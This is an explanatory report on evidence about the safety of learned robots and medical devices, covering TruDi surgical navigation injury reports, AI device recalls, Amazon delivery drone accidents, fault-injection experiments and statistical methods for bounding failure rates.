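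The best-known surgical case is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. It is not a robot, since the surgeon moves the instruments by hand. In 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson company that sold TruDi, announced that the system now used machine learning. By then TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The fluid that surrounds the brain leaked from one patient, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

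Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. The same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, but that figure means little unless we know what the company was measuring. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. It says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury.

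Nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after machine learning was added, so we can't tell whether the rise from eight reports to at least 100 reflects a higher rate per operation. Suppose surgeons had used it in 2,000 operations before and 25,000 afterwards. The rate would then be four reports per 1,000 operations in both periods. If the number of operations had stayed at 2,000, the rate would have risen more than twelvefold. The first period was also shorter, at about three years compared with four, and the new version may have contained other changes.

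Reporting habits may have changed too. Lawsuits can prompt people to report old incidents, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Injuries made up one in eight reports before the change and about one in ten afterwards, but only one injury was reported before the change, which is too few for a useful comparison. Even a steady share could result from more use, more reporting, or a device that had become worse in every respect.

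The alleged errors also don't closely match what the machine learning does. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Navigation systems generally find an instrument's position by tracking it with a sensor and aligning the patient's head with an earlier scan. If that alignment slips by 3 mm, the instrument appears 3 mm from its true position, whether or not the system uses machine learning.

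The learned feature could still have contributed. If a network outlined an artery in the wrong place or drew a path too close to one, the surgeon might hit the artery even if the screen showed the instrument's position correctly. A lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Either a position error or a labelling error could explain that. An investigator could distinguish them by comparing the saved display and tracking data with a scan that showed where the artery really was. Without that comparison, the reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi, but investigators can't tell from them whether its learned feature hurt anyone.

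### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than a report, because it usually means the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records in November 2024. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, 79 of which (43.4%) came within a year of clearance.

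The researchers estimate that 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years, so the 43% figure is not the share of devices recalled within a year. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device separately, so a single fault affecting several devices could count several times.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues describe the 43% as about double the figure for all devices that the FDA cleared by the same route, which doesn't require tests on patients. But many AI devices are too new to have had a recall in their second or third year, which exaggerates the share of recalls that come early. The estimates that allow for the devices' ages still show some early clustering, as about 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two.

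The recall categories don't identify learned components. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, but such an error can come from a neural network, a worn sensor or a mistake in ordinary code. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls. Manufacturers can correct a neural network by retraining it and sending out the new version as an update, so some faults in networks could be missing from the count. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

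Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, which examined 903 AI devices, also found that devices missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. It estimated that incorrect use roughly tripled the recall rate, with an uncertainty range from no effect to an elevenfold increase. Some recalls may therefore reflect how people used a device rather than errors by its network.

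### Drone accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents to determine their probable causes, and its investigations can be more detailed than an FDA report. Several recent cases involve the MK30, a six-propeller Amazon delivery drone that takes off, flies and lands by itself.

| Date | Drone | What happened | Official cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Amazon MK27, test flight | Fell about 50 m and set a field on fire | Hardware: motor failure |
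| Late 2024 | Light-show drone, Orlando | Hit a seven-year-old boy | Operator errors |
| December 2024 | Two Amazon MK30s, test flights | Cut their motors in mid-air | Wrong altitude after a software update |
| February 2025 | Amazon MK30, test flight | Hit a cart, then crashed | Failure to stay clear of an obstacle |
| October 2025 | Two Amazon MK30s, Arizona | Hit the same crane | None in the factual report |
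| November 2025 | Amazon MK30, Texas | Clipped an internet cable | No NTSB investigation |
| March 2026 | Pelican cargo drone | Hit a tree | Operator: wrong obstacle height |
| November 2026 | Amazon MK30, Michigan | Hit a fibre-optic cable | Not yet determined |

The official causes include no learned component, and there is little reason to suspect one in the hardware and operator failures. DroneXL (2022) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attributed the MK27's fall to its motors and another MK27 crash to a propeller. According to NTSB Reports (2026), an independent website that republishes the board's records, the Pelican had no lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or similar equipment for detecting obstacles. Its operator had overlooked a tree about 4.5 m taller than those around it. The NTSB noted that lidar could have detected the tree and aborted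 the landing.

The Orlando accident caused the worst injury in the table. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* summarises the NTSB's final report of September 2026. The show began with its flight area 18 m out of place, which brought the drones closer to the crowd, and the pilot had not updated the virtual boundary meant to contain them. He continued the show after losing control of 43 drones. One hit the boy at about 20 m/s, and he needed open-heart surgery. Going through the checklist again would have helped, and better obstacle detection might have too.

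The MK30 crashes of December 2024 are harder to classify. According to the NTSB's probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" led to a loss of power. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried in Claims Journal, reports that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. The two drones, 66 m and 56 m above the ground, calculated that they had landed and switched off their propellers. They crashed within four minutes of each other. A second drone is not an independent safeguard if it runs the same software in the same conditions.

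According to people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, the older MK27 also had two switches on its underside that the ground pressed on landing. Its software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a faulty lidar reading alone could not have confirmed one. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The company calls it irresponsible to assume that they would have prevented the crashes, and says it now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident. It declined to describe how the altitude system works. The public accounts therefore show that sensors and software failed, but not whether a neural network helped interpret the readings.

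In the February 2025 test, Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, rose again without a command, began to swing and crashed. The MK30's detect-and-avoid function, which notices other aircraft and manoeuvres clear of them, had noticed the drone above, but the MK30 may have failed to detect the cart, or it may have detected the cart and given priority to avoiding the other drone. A better network would help only if the MK30 had failed to detect the cart.

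The NTSB did not visit the scene, and its report doesn't establish which explanation is right. The report lists the accident under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the flight was a test of an automatic landing. Anyone searching accident records by category for perception failures would miss this accident.

The crane collisions were partly a failure of planning. According to NTSB Reports (2025), Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 a.m., workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan wasn't due until around midday. Unmanned Airspace reports that the first drone's data stopped at 9:49, about 45 m from the crane. The second drone left the depot more than seven minutes later and hit the same crane. If Amazon had grounded its drones as soon as it lost contact with the first, it would have prevented the second collision, regardless of what the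 drones' cameras could detect. Nobody was seriously injured, though Gizmodo reports that one person was checked for smoke inhalation after the drones caught fire. The factual report doesn't mention whether either drone detected the crane.

The two cable strikes most closely match a known weakness of learned vision, which has difficulty detecting thin wires. In Texas, an Amazon MK30 clipped an internet cable just after making a delivery, then made an automatic emergency landing, Amazon told Fox Business for *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB decided not to, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A year later in Michigan, another MK30 rose into a cable after a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon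 delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt in the Michigan crash. A network may have missed both cables, but the drones may also have had no upward-facing sensor that could detect a wire, or planning software that did not account for a detected wire.

### What investigators would need

To attribute an accident to a learned component, investigators need the exact software version, including the network's weights, because two drones of the same model can behave differently if one has received an update. They also need the network's inputs from just before the accident, its outputs, and the commands the rest of the machine gave in response. They can then run the same inputs through the same network and check whether it repeats the error.

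Investigators must then find out whether the network's error contributed to the accident. For the February 2025 crash, they could replace the network's output with the cart's true position and rerun the landing in simulation. If the simulated drone still hit the cart, the fault would lie in the planning or control software. Bahnam and colleagues did something similar for their racing drone by applying a sensor correction to recordings of failed flights.

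Saving the inputs is practical for a drone. A camera that takes 30 black-and-white images a second, each with 500,000 one-byte pixels, produces 15 megabytes a second. The last minute of flight would take up 900 megabytes without compression, which fits easily on a memory card. In surgery, a recorder that kept only the last minute would often miss the error, because an injury may not show until later. One of the TruDi patients had left hospital before it became apparent that she had suffered a stroke. Hospitals would need to keep the images and instrument positions from the whole operation, and an independent investigator would need access to them.

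Crash records for partly automated cars have similar gaps. The NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) criticises the lack of federal requirements for recording data in these cars and finds that manufacturers don't know enough about crashes that happen while the automation is on. The NTSB has called for crash data recording and automatic crash notification.

Calculating an accident rate requires records of uneventful flights and operations as well as accidents. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, which would be about 1,000 flight hours if each flight lasted ten minutes. To tell whether a software update had made the drones safer, investigators would have to divide those hours between software versions. Flight hours are also a poor measure of exposure to cables, since both cable strikes happened just after a delivery. It would be more useful to count deliveries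 to places with overhead cables and the times a drone detected and avoided a cable.

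## Measuring the effect of injected faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt a value inside the system and record what follows. This way they know exactly what went wrong and when, whereas accident investigators start with a crash and have to look for the wrong value that caused it.

### The procedure

An engineer chooses a variable, such as the speed that a drone's planner requests, and decides what wrong value to insert, when to insert it and how long to leave it there. The engineer then runs the whole system and compares the result with fault-free runs of the same task, often called golden runs.

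A fault is masked if the run ends as it would have without the fault. A run is degraded if the machine completes the task more slowly or less accurately, failed if the machine doesn't complete the task, and hazardous if the machine enters a state that could injure someone. Suppose the planner requests 3 m/s and the engineer changes this to 6 m/s. If the change lasts a tenth of a second, the drone barely has time to speed up. If it lasts two seconds, the drone may overshoot a waypoint and have to turn back, or hit any wall behind the waypoint. Because the same fault can be harmless at one moment and serious at another, the engineer repeats the experiment, changing many variables to different values, at different moments and for different durations.

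The experiments below mostly measure task completion, so they would not detect a hazard if the machine still finished its task, as in the near miss with a power cable described earlier.

### Silent data corruption in drone software

Some hardware errors crash a program, and the computer can restart it. Others, including many flipped bits, change a number without stopping the program or triggering a warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

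*MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) measured how bit flips in flight software affect a simulated drone flying past obstacles to a destination. The software used conventional perception, planning and control, with no neural network. The researchers ran 100 flights for each software routine, flipping one bit in that routine once per flight. They also ran 100 flights without injected faults for comparison.

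Faults in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57.3% and lowered the success rate by up to 8%. Faults in two perception routines, which turn depth readings into a 3D map, had little effect. If a flipped bit erases one occupied cell from the map, the cells around it still mark the obstacle. A wrong waypoint or speed can do more damage because no neighbouring values compensate for it. A third perception routine, which checks the path for collisions, was more sensitive to faults than the other two.

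Other perception errors can still impair a drone. Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*, added random noise to the depth readings of a simulated drone. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2 m, the success rate fell from 100% to 82%, and the average flight time rose from 124 to 262 seconds because the drone kept replanning around obstacles that looked larger than they were. Smoke and low sun resemble this noise more than a single flipped bit because they also affect many neighbouring pixels at once.

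Hsiao and colleagues then tested two ways to recover from a flipped bit. Both monitor how much the values passed between stages change from one moment to the next. The Gaussian method keeps a running average and standard deviation for each value's changes. If a change is too many standard deviations from the average, the stage that produced it repeats its calculation. The other method uses an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses all the monitored values into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. It is trained on fault-free flights, so a poor reconstruction suggests a fault. When that happens, the software repeats the control calculation. The autoencoder can detect values that look normal separately but don't fit together.

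| Simulated environment | No fault | One fault per flight | With Gaussian method | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100.0% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95.0% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Dense obstacles | 85.0% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% |

Hsiao and colleagues report that the Gaussian method recovered up to 89.6% of failures and the autoencoder up to 100%. These figures are shares of the success rate lost to the faults. Among sparse obstacles, the faults lowered the success rate by 6.7 percentage points, and the Gaussian method recovered 6.0 of them, or 89.6%. On the farm, it recovered about 74% of the loss. The autoencoder recovered the full loss in two of the four environments, although one flight in twenty among sparse obstacles still failed, the same rate as without faults.

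Each environment had only 100 golden runs and 300 flights in each of the other columns, so the true loss among sparse obstacles could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The two methods differ more clearly in speed. Recomputing the control command takes 0.46 ms, but recomputing the map for the Gaussian method takes about 289 ms, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 2.9 m.

### Bit errors in learned navigation

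Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, injected faults into neural networks trained by reinforcement learning for two simulated tasks. In one, an agent crossed a small grid to a goal while avoiding traps. In the other, a drone flew indoors using its front camera, and the score was the average distance it covered before a collision. The faults were flipped bits and bits stuck permanently at 0 or 1.

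Faults during training matter if a drone keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In the grid task, a few flipped bits early in training did little harm, because the network relearned what it had lost within several practice runs. Many flips near the end left it with a worse policy. Sticking even 0.7% of the bits at 0 had a negligible effect, but sticking 0.2% at 1 noticeably damaged training. The network's weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so forcing a bit to 0 usually changed nothing, while forcing it to 1 often turned a small weight into a large one.

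After training, a fault lasting a single step hardly affected the grid task, since the agent could correct a wrong move with its next one. A flipped bit that stayed in memory affected every later step and did much more damage. In the drone's network, flipped bits in the camera image had little effect, but flipped bits in the weights had a larger effect because the network reuses many of its weights across the whole image. The last layer was the most vulnerable, as its outputs directly determine the drone's next action.

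The damage also depends on which bit flips, as in the earlier example of the stored 0.5. In these networks' numbers, each place is worth twice as much as the one to its right. Wan, Anwar and colleagues compared 16-bit formats that divide the bits differently between whole numbers and fractions. With four bits for the whole-number part, the highest bit is worth 8, and flipping it can turn a weight of 0.5 into 8.5. With ten bits, the highest is worth 512, and the same weight can become 512.5. In both formats, the lowest fraction bit is worth less than 0.04. The format with four whole-number bits was consistently more resilient to faults, because it had enough range for the real weights but limited how large an error a flip could cause.

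Large errors are also the easiest to catch. The researchers recorded the range of normal values in each layer, added a 10% margin, and made the software skip calculations involving any value outside the widened range. This doubled the agent's success rate in the grid and improved the drone's score by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. An error inside the normal range, such as a weight that changes from 0.1 to 0.6, can still go undetected.

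### Faults in newer robot policies

Many recent robots use one large network to plan and a smaller one to choose each movement. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected calculation errors into a system of this kind, mainly in the video game Minecraft. The success rate collapsed when about two in 100 million bits in the planner's calculations were wrong, but with errors in the movement network, it held up until about one in 10,000 bits were wrong. One mistaken plan can misdirect the agent for hundreds of steps, whereas the movement network chooses a new movement at every step. The planner, a large language model, also has a few internal values far larger than the rest, which made a later step in its calculations especially sensitive to errors.

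Errors had little effect while the agent was looking for a tree but often made it fail while it was chopping one down, which requires precise movements in the right order. The surgical equivalent might be a fault during clipping or cutting, though a game can't show how much tissue such a fault would damage. Limiting extreme values helped, as it had in the earlier drone study. Replacing out-of-range results with zero raised the planner's success rate on one task from 0% to 85% at an error rate of one bit in 100,000.

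Other researchers inject faults into the robot's movements or surroundings instead of its computer. Several use LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), one vision-language-action model completed 91.3% of the ordinary tasks but 56.3% after injected failures. A recovery method raised this to 74.0% when its timing was matched to the disturbance, and to 64.4% when it had to infer the timing from the robot's own movements. The 64.4% figure is the better guide to real use, where the timing of a fault also has to be inferred.

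*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes the scene partway through a task. It pairs each run with an undisturbed one that has the same starting state, random seed and movements up to the change. This shows which successes the change turned into failures, while comparing overall success rates shows only the net loss. It tested 14 policies on all eight kinds of change, and the largest shared losses came from changes to the scene's geometry and to what the robot observed. No family of policies was consistently better than the others.

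*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) alters the robot's setup, including the alignment between camera and arm and the rate at which the robot receives commands. It has 11 kinds of change at five severities. According to *SEAR* (2026), it makes one change at a time and keeps the task fixed. Earlier tests left out most of these changes, so a policy could seem robust while depending on the exact setup of one robot. The racing drone described earlier had this kind of problem when crashes shifted its camera. For surgery, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tests learned dVRK policies with 20 kinds of failure, including sensor and motor anomalies.

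### Corrupted movements in a surgical robot

Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, used a simulated Raven II, an open-source surgical robot. Two people recorded 20 fault-free demonstrations of picking up a block, carrying it and dropping it into a container. The researchers then injected faults into these recordings, rather than into a neural network, by changing the gripper's opening angle and the position of its tip, and replayed the altered recordings through the robot's control software.

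The 651 injections caused 498 errors. The robot dropped the block early in 392 cases and failed to release it in 106. Grouping the results by gripper angle shows why:

| Injected gripper angle | Injections | Block dropped early | Block not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.8 radians, shorter faults | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3–0.8 radians, longer faults | 96 | 0 | 94 |
| 0.9–1.0 radians | 140 | 72 | 12 |
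| 1.1–1.6 radians | 343 | 318 | 0 |

A small angle keeps the gripper closed, which does no harm while it is carrying the block. If the fault lasts past the planned release, the block stays in the gripper. A large angle opens the gripper, which usually drops the block, however long the fault lasts.

The overall error rate of 76% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since more than half of the injections opened the gripper to at least 1.1 radians. With only the shorter, small-angle faults, the rate would have been about 3%. Changing the angle also caused more errors than changing the position. But the paper lists position changes of at least 3 m, which is implausible for a robot working at a table and may be a mistake in the units, so engineers can't use the result to decide how many millimetres of position error are safe.

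In *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019) injected similar faults into a physical Raven II. They treat a dropped block, which is harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dropping a needle or cancerous tissue inside a patient. They also list hitting an obstacle as a possible result of a wrong position.

These experiments are still useful for learned systems, because a robot given a wrong position moves to it whether the error came from a broken sensor or a neural network. The simulation suggests that if a network wrongly set the gripper to 1.2 radians while the robot was carrying something, the robot would probably drop it. The simulation doesn't measure how often a network would make that mistake. The recorded movements also couldn't change in response to the fault, whereas a surgeon might close the gripper in time, and a learned policy might correct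 the error or make it worse.

More realistic faults would make fault-injection experiments more useful. *Improving the realism of robotic surgery simulation* (2024) models the positioning errors measured on a real dVRK and injects errors of the same size and pattern into a simulated one.

### How often the fault occurs

Fault injection estimates the probability of failure once a fault has occurred. To estimate how often the machine will fail, engineers also need to know how often the fault occurs:

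failures per hour = faults per hour × probability of failure given a fault

Fault injection measures how often a corruption makes a flight fail, but a risk estimate also requires the rate at which corruptions occur. Suppose 7% of silent data corruptions cause a flight to fail, close to the drop in successful flights that *MAVFI* reported among sparse obstacles. If a drone's computer suffers one corruption in a million hours, these faults will cause about 70 failed flights in a billion flight hours. If it suffers one in a thousand hours, they will cause about 70,000. The estimate must also include the probability that a failed flight injures someone and the severity of the injury.

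Researchers often choose fault rates without measuring them in the machine's normal use. *NAPER* (2025), which tests protection for neural networks on small computers, flips between one bit in 10 million and one in 100,000, in line with earlier studies. In a network with 10 million 16-bit weights, that means 16 to 1,600 flipped bits. Using the same rates makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that a drone's computer will ever have so many errors at once. Radiation tests can help engineers estimate some of the real error rates. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), researchers exposed a chip running a neural network to a neutron beam, which causes errors much faster than natural radiation. Engineers can scale such results down to normal conditions, but the results don't cover errors from low voltage or ageing parts.

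How often faults occur in each part of the software can also change which part deserves the most attention. *MAVFI* injected the same number of faults into perception, planning and control, but a map update takes about 600 times as long as a control calculation, so a random error is more likely to occur during a single map update than during a single control calculation. Depending on how often each calculation runs, control may cause fewer failures overall even if it is more sensitive to each fault.

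*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a review of 139 papers, which found that researchers concentrate on silent corruption and give less attention to crashes and frozen computers. Even a short freeze can be dangerous, because it delays braking just as missed frames do.

Random injection can also miss rare but dangerous faults. Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues calculate that simulating 1,000 four-minute flights takes about 2.8 days for a single scenario. They describe a faster method for self-driving cars that predicts which faults will be dangerous and found 561 critical ones in under four hours. Engineers can use this method to decide what to fix first, but the share of dangerous faults it finds is not the probability that a random fault will cause a failure, because it looks specifically for dangerous ones.

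## Estimating the probability of failure from simulation and tests

Engineers estimate how often a machine fails in ordinary conditions, without injected faults, by running it many times in simulation or in reality and counting the failures. A reliable machine fails so rarely that this can require an impractical number of trials, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one.

### Counting failures

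Suppose a machine fails in a share p of its trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a machine completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A machine with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is close when n is about 30 or more, but the exact formula is better for smaller n. Kim and colleagues' robot completed every procedure on eight pig gallbladders, which gives an exact upper limit of 31%, compared with 37.5% from 3/n.

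Showing that a drone fails no more than once in a million flight hours takes about three million hours without a failure. One drone flying day and night would need 342 years. Amazon's delivery fleet would need more than eight years at the 1,000 flight hours a day estimated earlier. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If Amazon retrained a network during those years, the hours flown with the old version would be weaker evidence, because the new version might fail in different situations.

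Tests of surgical policies are far smaller. Wang and colleagues gave each suture-following policy 20 attempts in each condition, so even a policy that succeeded every time could have a true failure rate of up to 14%. With both cameras, π0 succeeded 15 times and ACT 10 times. These results are compatible with true success rates of about 51% to 91% for π0 and 27% to 73% for ACT, so π0's lead could be due to chance. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* tests learned failure detectors, also in sets of 20 runs, so the same arithmetic applies to them.

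Engineers need to observe failures to estimate a failure rate, though they can put an upper limit on it without seeing any. With k failures, the typical random error is about 1/√k of the estimate, or about 10% for 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, or about one in 2,800. Observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs on average, which at one minute each would keep a real robot running continuously for more than six months.

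### Finding the errors that cause collisions

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials and work out which errors cause the failures. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, did this for camera-based detect and avoid. In their simulation, a network searches each camera image for another aircraft. When it finds one, the aircraft carrying the camera interrogates the other to get its relative height and speed. A conventional controller then commands a climb or descent at 8 m/s, or no manoeuvre. The researchers counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally at the same time.

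The effect of a missed detection depends on when it happens. If two aircraft are approaching at the same height, one of them, climbing at 8 m/s, needs a little over six seconds to gain 50 m. A miss 30 seconds before they meet does little harm, because the network will have many more chances to detect the other aircraft. A miss at seven seconds may determine whether they collide. A miss at three seconds makes no difference, because a manoeuvre would already be too late.

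To calculate the risk of collision after each miss, the researchers worked backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, a method called dynamic programming. In a simplified version, the network has one chance each second to detect the other aircraft, succeeds 40% of the time, and prevents the collision if it succeeds at least once by the last useful chance. A miss at that last chance makes a collision certain. A miss one second earlier leaves a 60% chance of a collision, because the network would have to miss once more. A miss ten seconds earlier leaves a chance of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The full calculation also includes the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the controller's previous command.

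The researchers used these costs in two ways. One was to change the quantity that the network minimises during training, known as the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × collision risk caused by the error

Here λ sets how much weight the risk receives. The other was to generate more training images of situations where a detection makes a large difference, mostly those with just enough time left to avoid a collision.

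The researchers trained each network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator and tested it in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without an avoidance maneuver. On a separate set of 1,000 images, they also measured recall, the share of aircraft the network detected, and precision, the share of its detections that were aircraft.

| Training | Near mid-air collisions | Recall | Precision |
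|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Risk added to the loss | slightly fewer | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| More images of risky situations | 33% fewer | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Near mid-air collisions fell by more than a third, but recall hardly changed, so comparing recall alone would have shown almost no benefit. Most of the improvement came from the choice of training images. The researchers trained only three networks with each method, so the difference between 33% and 37% may be due to chance.

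The direction of an error can matter as much as its timing. Corso and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the angle of a pendulum that a motor was balancing upright. If the network overestimates a slight lean, the motor still pushes the pendulum back, but if it estimates no lean, the motor does nothing and the pendulum may fall. Adding risk to the training loss raised the average time before a fall from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. Developers of surgical robots could likewise penalise overestimates of the distance to tissue more heavily than underestimates.

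The method depends on how well the simulation represents perception errors. The risk calculation treats each miss as independent once the positions of the aircraft are known. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of leading to another, as in the earlier model of clustered misses, a miss ten seconds before the last useful chance to detect the other aircraft would leave a 35% chance of collision instead of 0.6%. The training would then give early misses too little weight. The method also assumes that the other aircraft will answer a radio request for its distance and height. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that gliders and ultralights may not carry a transponder, the device that answers these requests. For those aircraft, the camera or another sensor would also have to measure distance and height. Corso and colleagues state that their method does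 not guarantee safety and that networks trained with it still need separate validation.

### Working back from collision risk to a requirement

A company buying a camera system needs to know how good its detection must be. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, start with an acceptable probability of failure and look for all the designs that meet it. They describe a camera system by its horizontal field of view and by two numbers for how detection declines with distance. The chance of detecting an aircraft at distance r is

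P(r) = y₀ × (1 − r/x₀)

for distances between 200 m and 1,000 m, and zero outside that range. The number y₀ sets the overall height of the line, and x₀ is the distance at which the line would reach zero. With y₀ at 1 and x₀ at 2,000 m, the system would detect an aircraft 75% of the time at 500 m and 50% of the time at just under 1,000 m.

The researchers chose these lines to lie at or below the detection rates of real networks. In 200 simulated encounters, the lines produced more near mid-air collisions than the networks did, so a requirement based on them should be conservative. The acceptable limit was a near mid-air collision in 30% of encounters, in a set where every encounter would have led to one without avoidance. The researchers used this limit to test the method, not as a target for aviation.

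Testing every design in simulation would take about 35 million runs, because 21 values for each of the two numbers in the formula and eight fields of view make 3,528 designs, at 10,000 simulated encounters each. Katz and colleagues needed fewer runs because they used the results so far to choose which design to simulate next, and counted each result as partial evidence about similar designs. They added a design to the safe list only when they calculated at least a 95% probability that its failure rate was below the limit.

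In a simpler test with the balancing pendulum, this method found most of the safe designs within 500 simulations, compared with 4.41 million for the full grid. After 2,000 simulations, it had also listed two unsafe designs as safe. This mistake is more serious than missing a safe design, which only narrows the choice, because an engineer could build an unsafe design believing that it met the requirement.

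With a list like this, an engineer could check whether a longer detection range makes up for a narrower field of view. But none of the three numbers measures how long the gaps between detections last, which strongly affected collisions in Piazzoni and colleagues' car simulation. Developers could add gap length as a fourth number, but trying ten values for it would make the full grid ten times larger.

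### Guarantees for unseen environments

Policies often perform better in the environments used to train them than in new ones. PAC-Bayes bounds put a limit on a policy's average cost in new environments. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply this bound to robots:

true cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

- The cost of a run is a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe flight. The training cost is the average over the training environments, and the true cost is the average over all the environments the robot might meet.
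- N is the number of training environments. They must be independent samples from the same distribution as the future ones.
- δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong because the training environments happened to be unusually easy. A δ of 0.01 gives 99% confidence.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the robot's choice of policy from a starting point that engineers fixed before using the data. The robot picks a policy at random for each environment, and training changes the probabilities. If 100 policies start out equally likely and training settles on one, KL is ln 100, or about 4.6.
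- ln is the natural logarithm.

A large KL means that training had a lot of freedom to fit the particular training environments, so a low training cost is weaker evidence of a low cost in new environments. Training on more environments shrinks the whole term under the square root.

Even with a perfect training record, the formula allows a considerable failure rate. If N is 1,000, δ is 0.01, and the training cost and KL are both zero, then 2√N/δ is about 6,325 and its logarithm is about 8.75. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.066, so the formula allows a true failure rate of up to 6.6%. Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter but more complicated version for their final results, which gives about 0.9% here. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million environments would still take about 13.5 million training environments with the tighter version, or ten trillion with the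 simple one.

If engineers have 1,000 new environments for a separate test, the rule of three gives a tighter limit than PAC-Bayes. With no failures, the upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 0.5% at 99%. PAC-Bayes is useful when environments are scarce, because engineers can use the same ones for both training and the guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the approach on a Parrot Swing, a 75 g drone, which had to fly among large cylinders at 2 m/s for five seconds and land safely. The drone used simple steering rules that turned it away from nearby obstacles. The researchers simulated 100 such rules in 1,000 obstacle layouts, and training determined how often the drone would use each rule. The tighter bound guaranteed an average success rate of at least 88.6%, with 99% confidence. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

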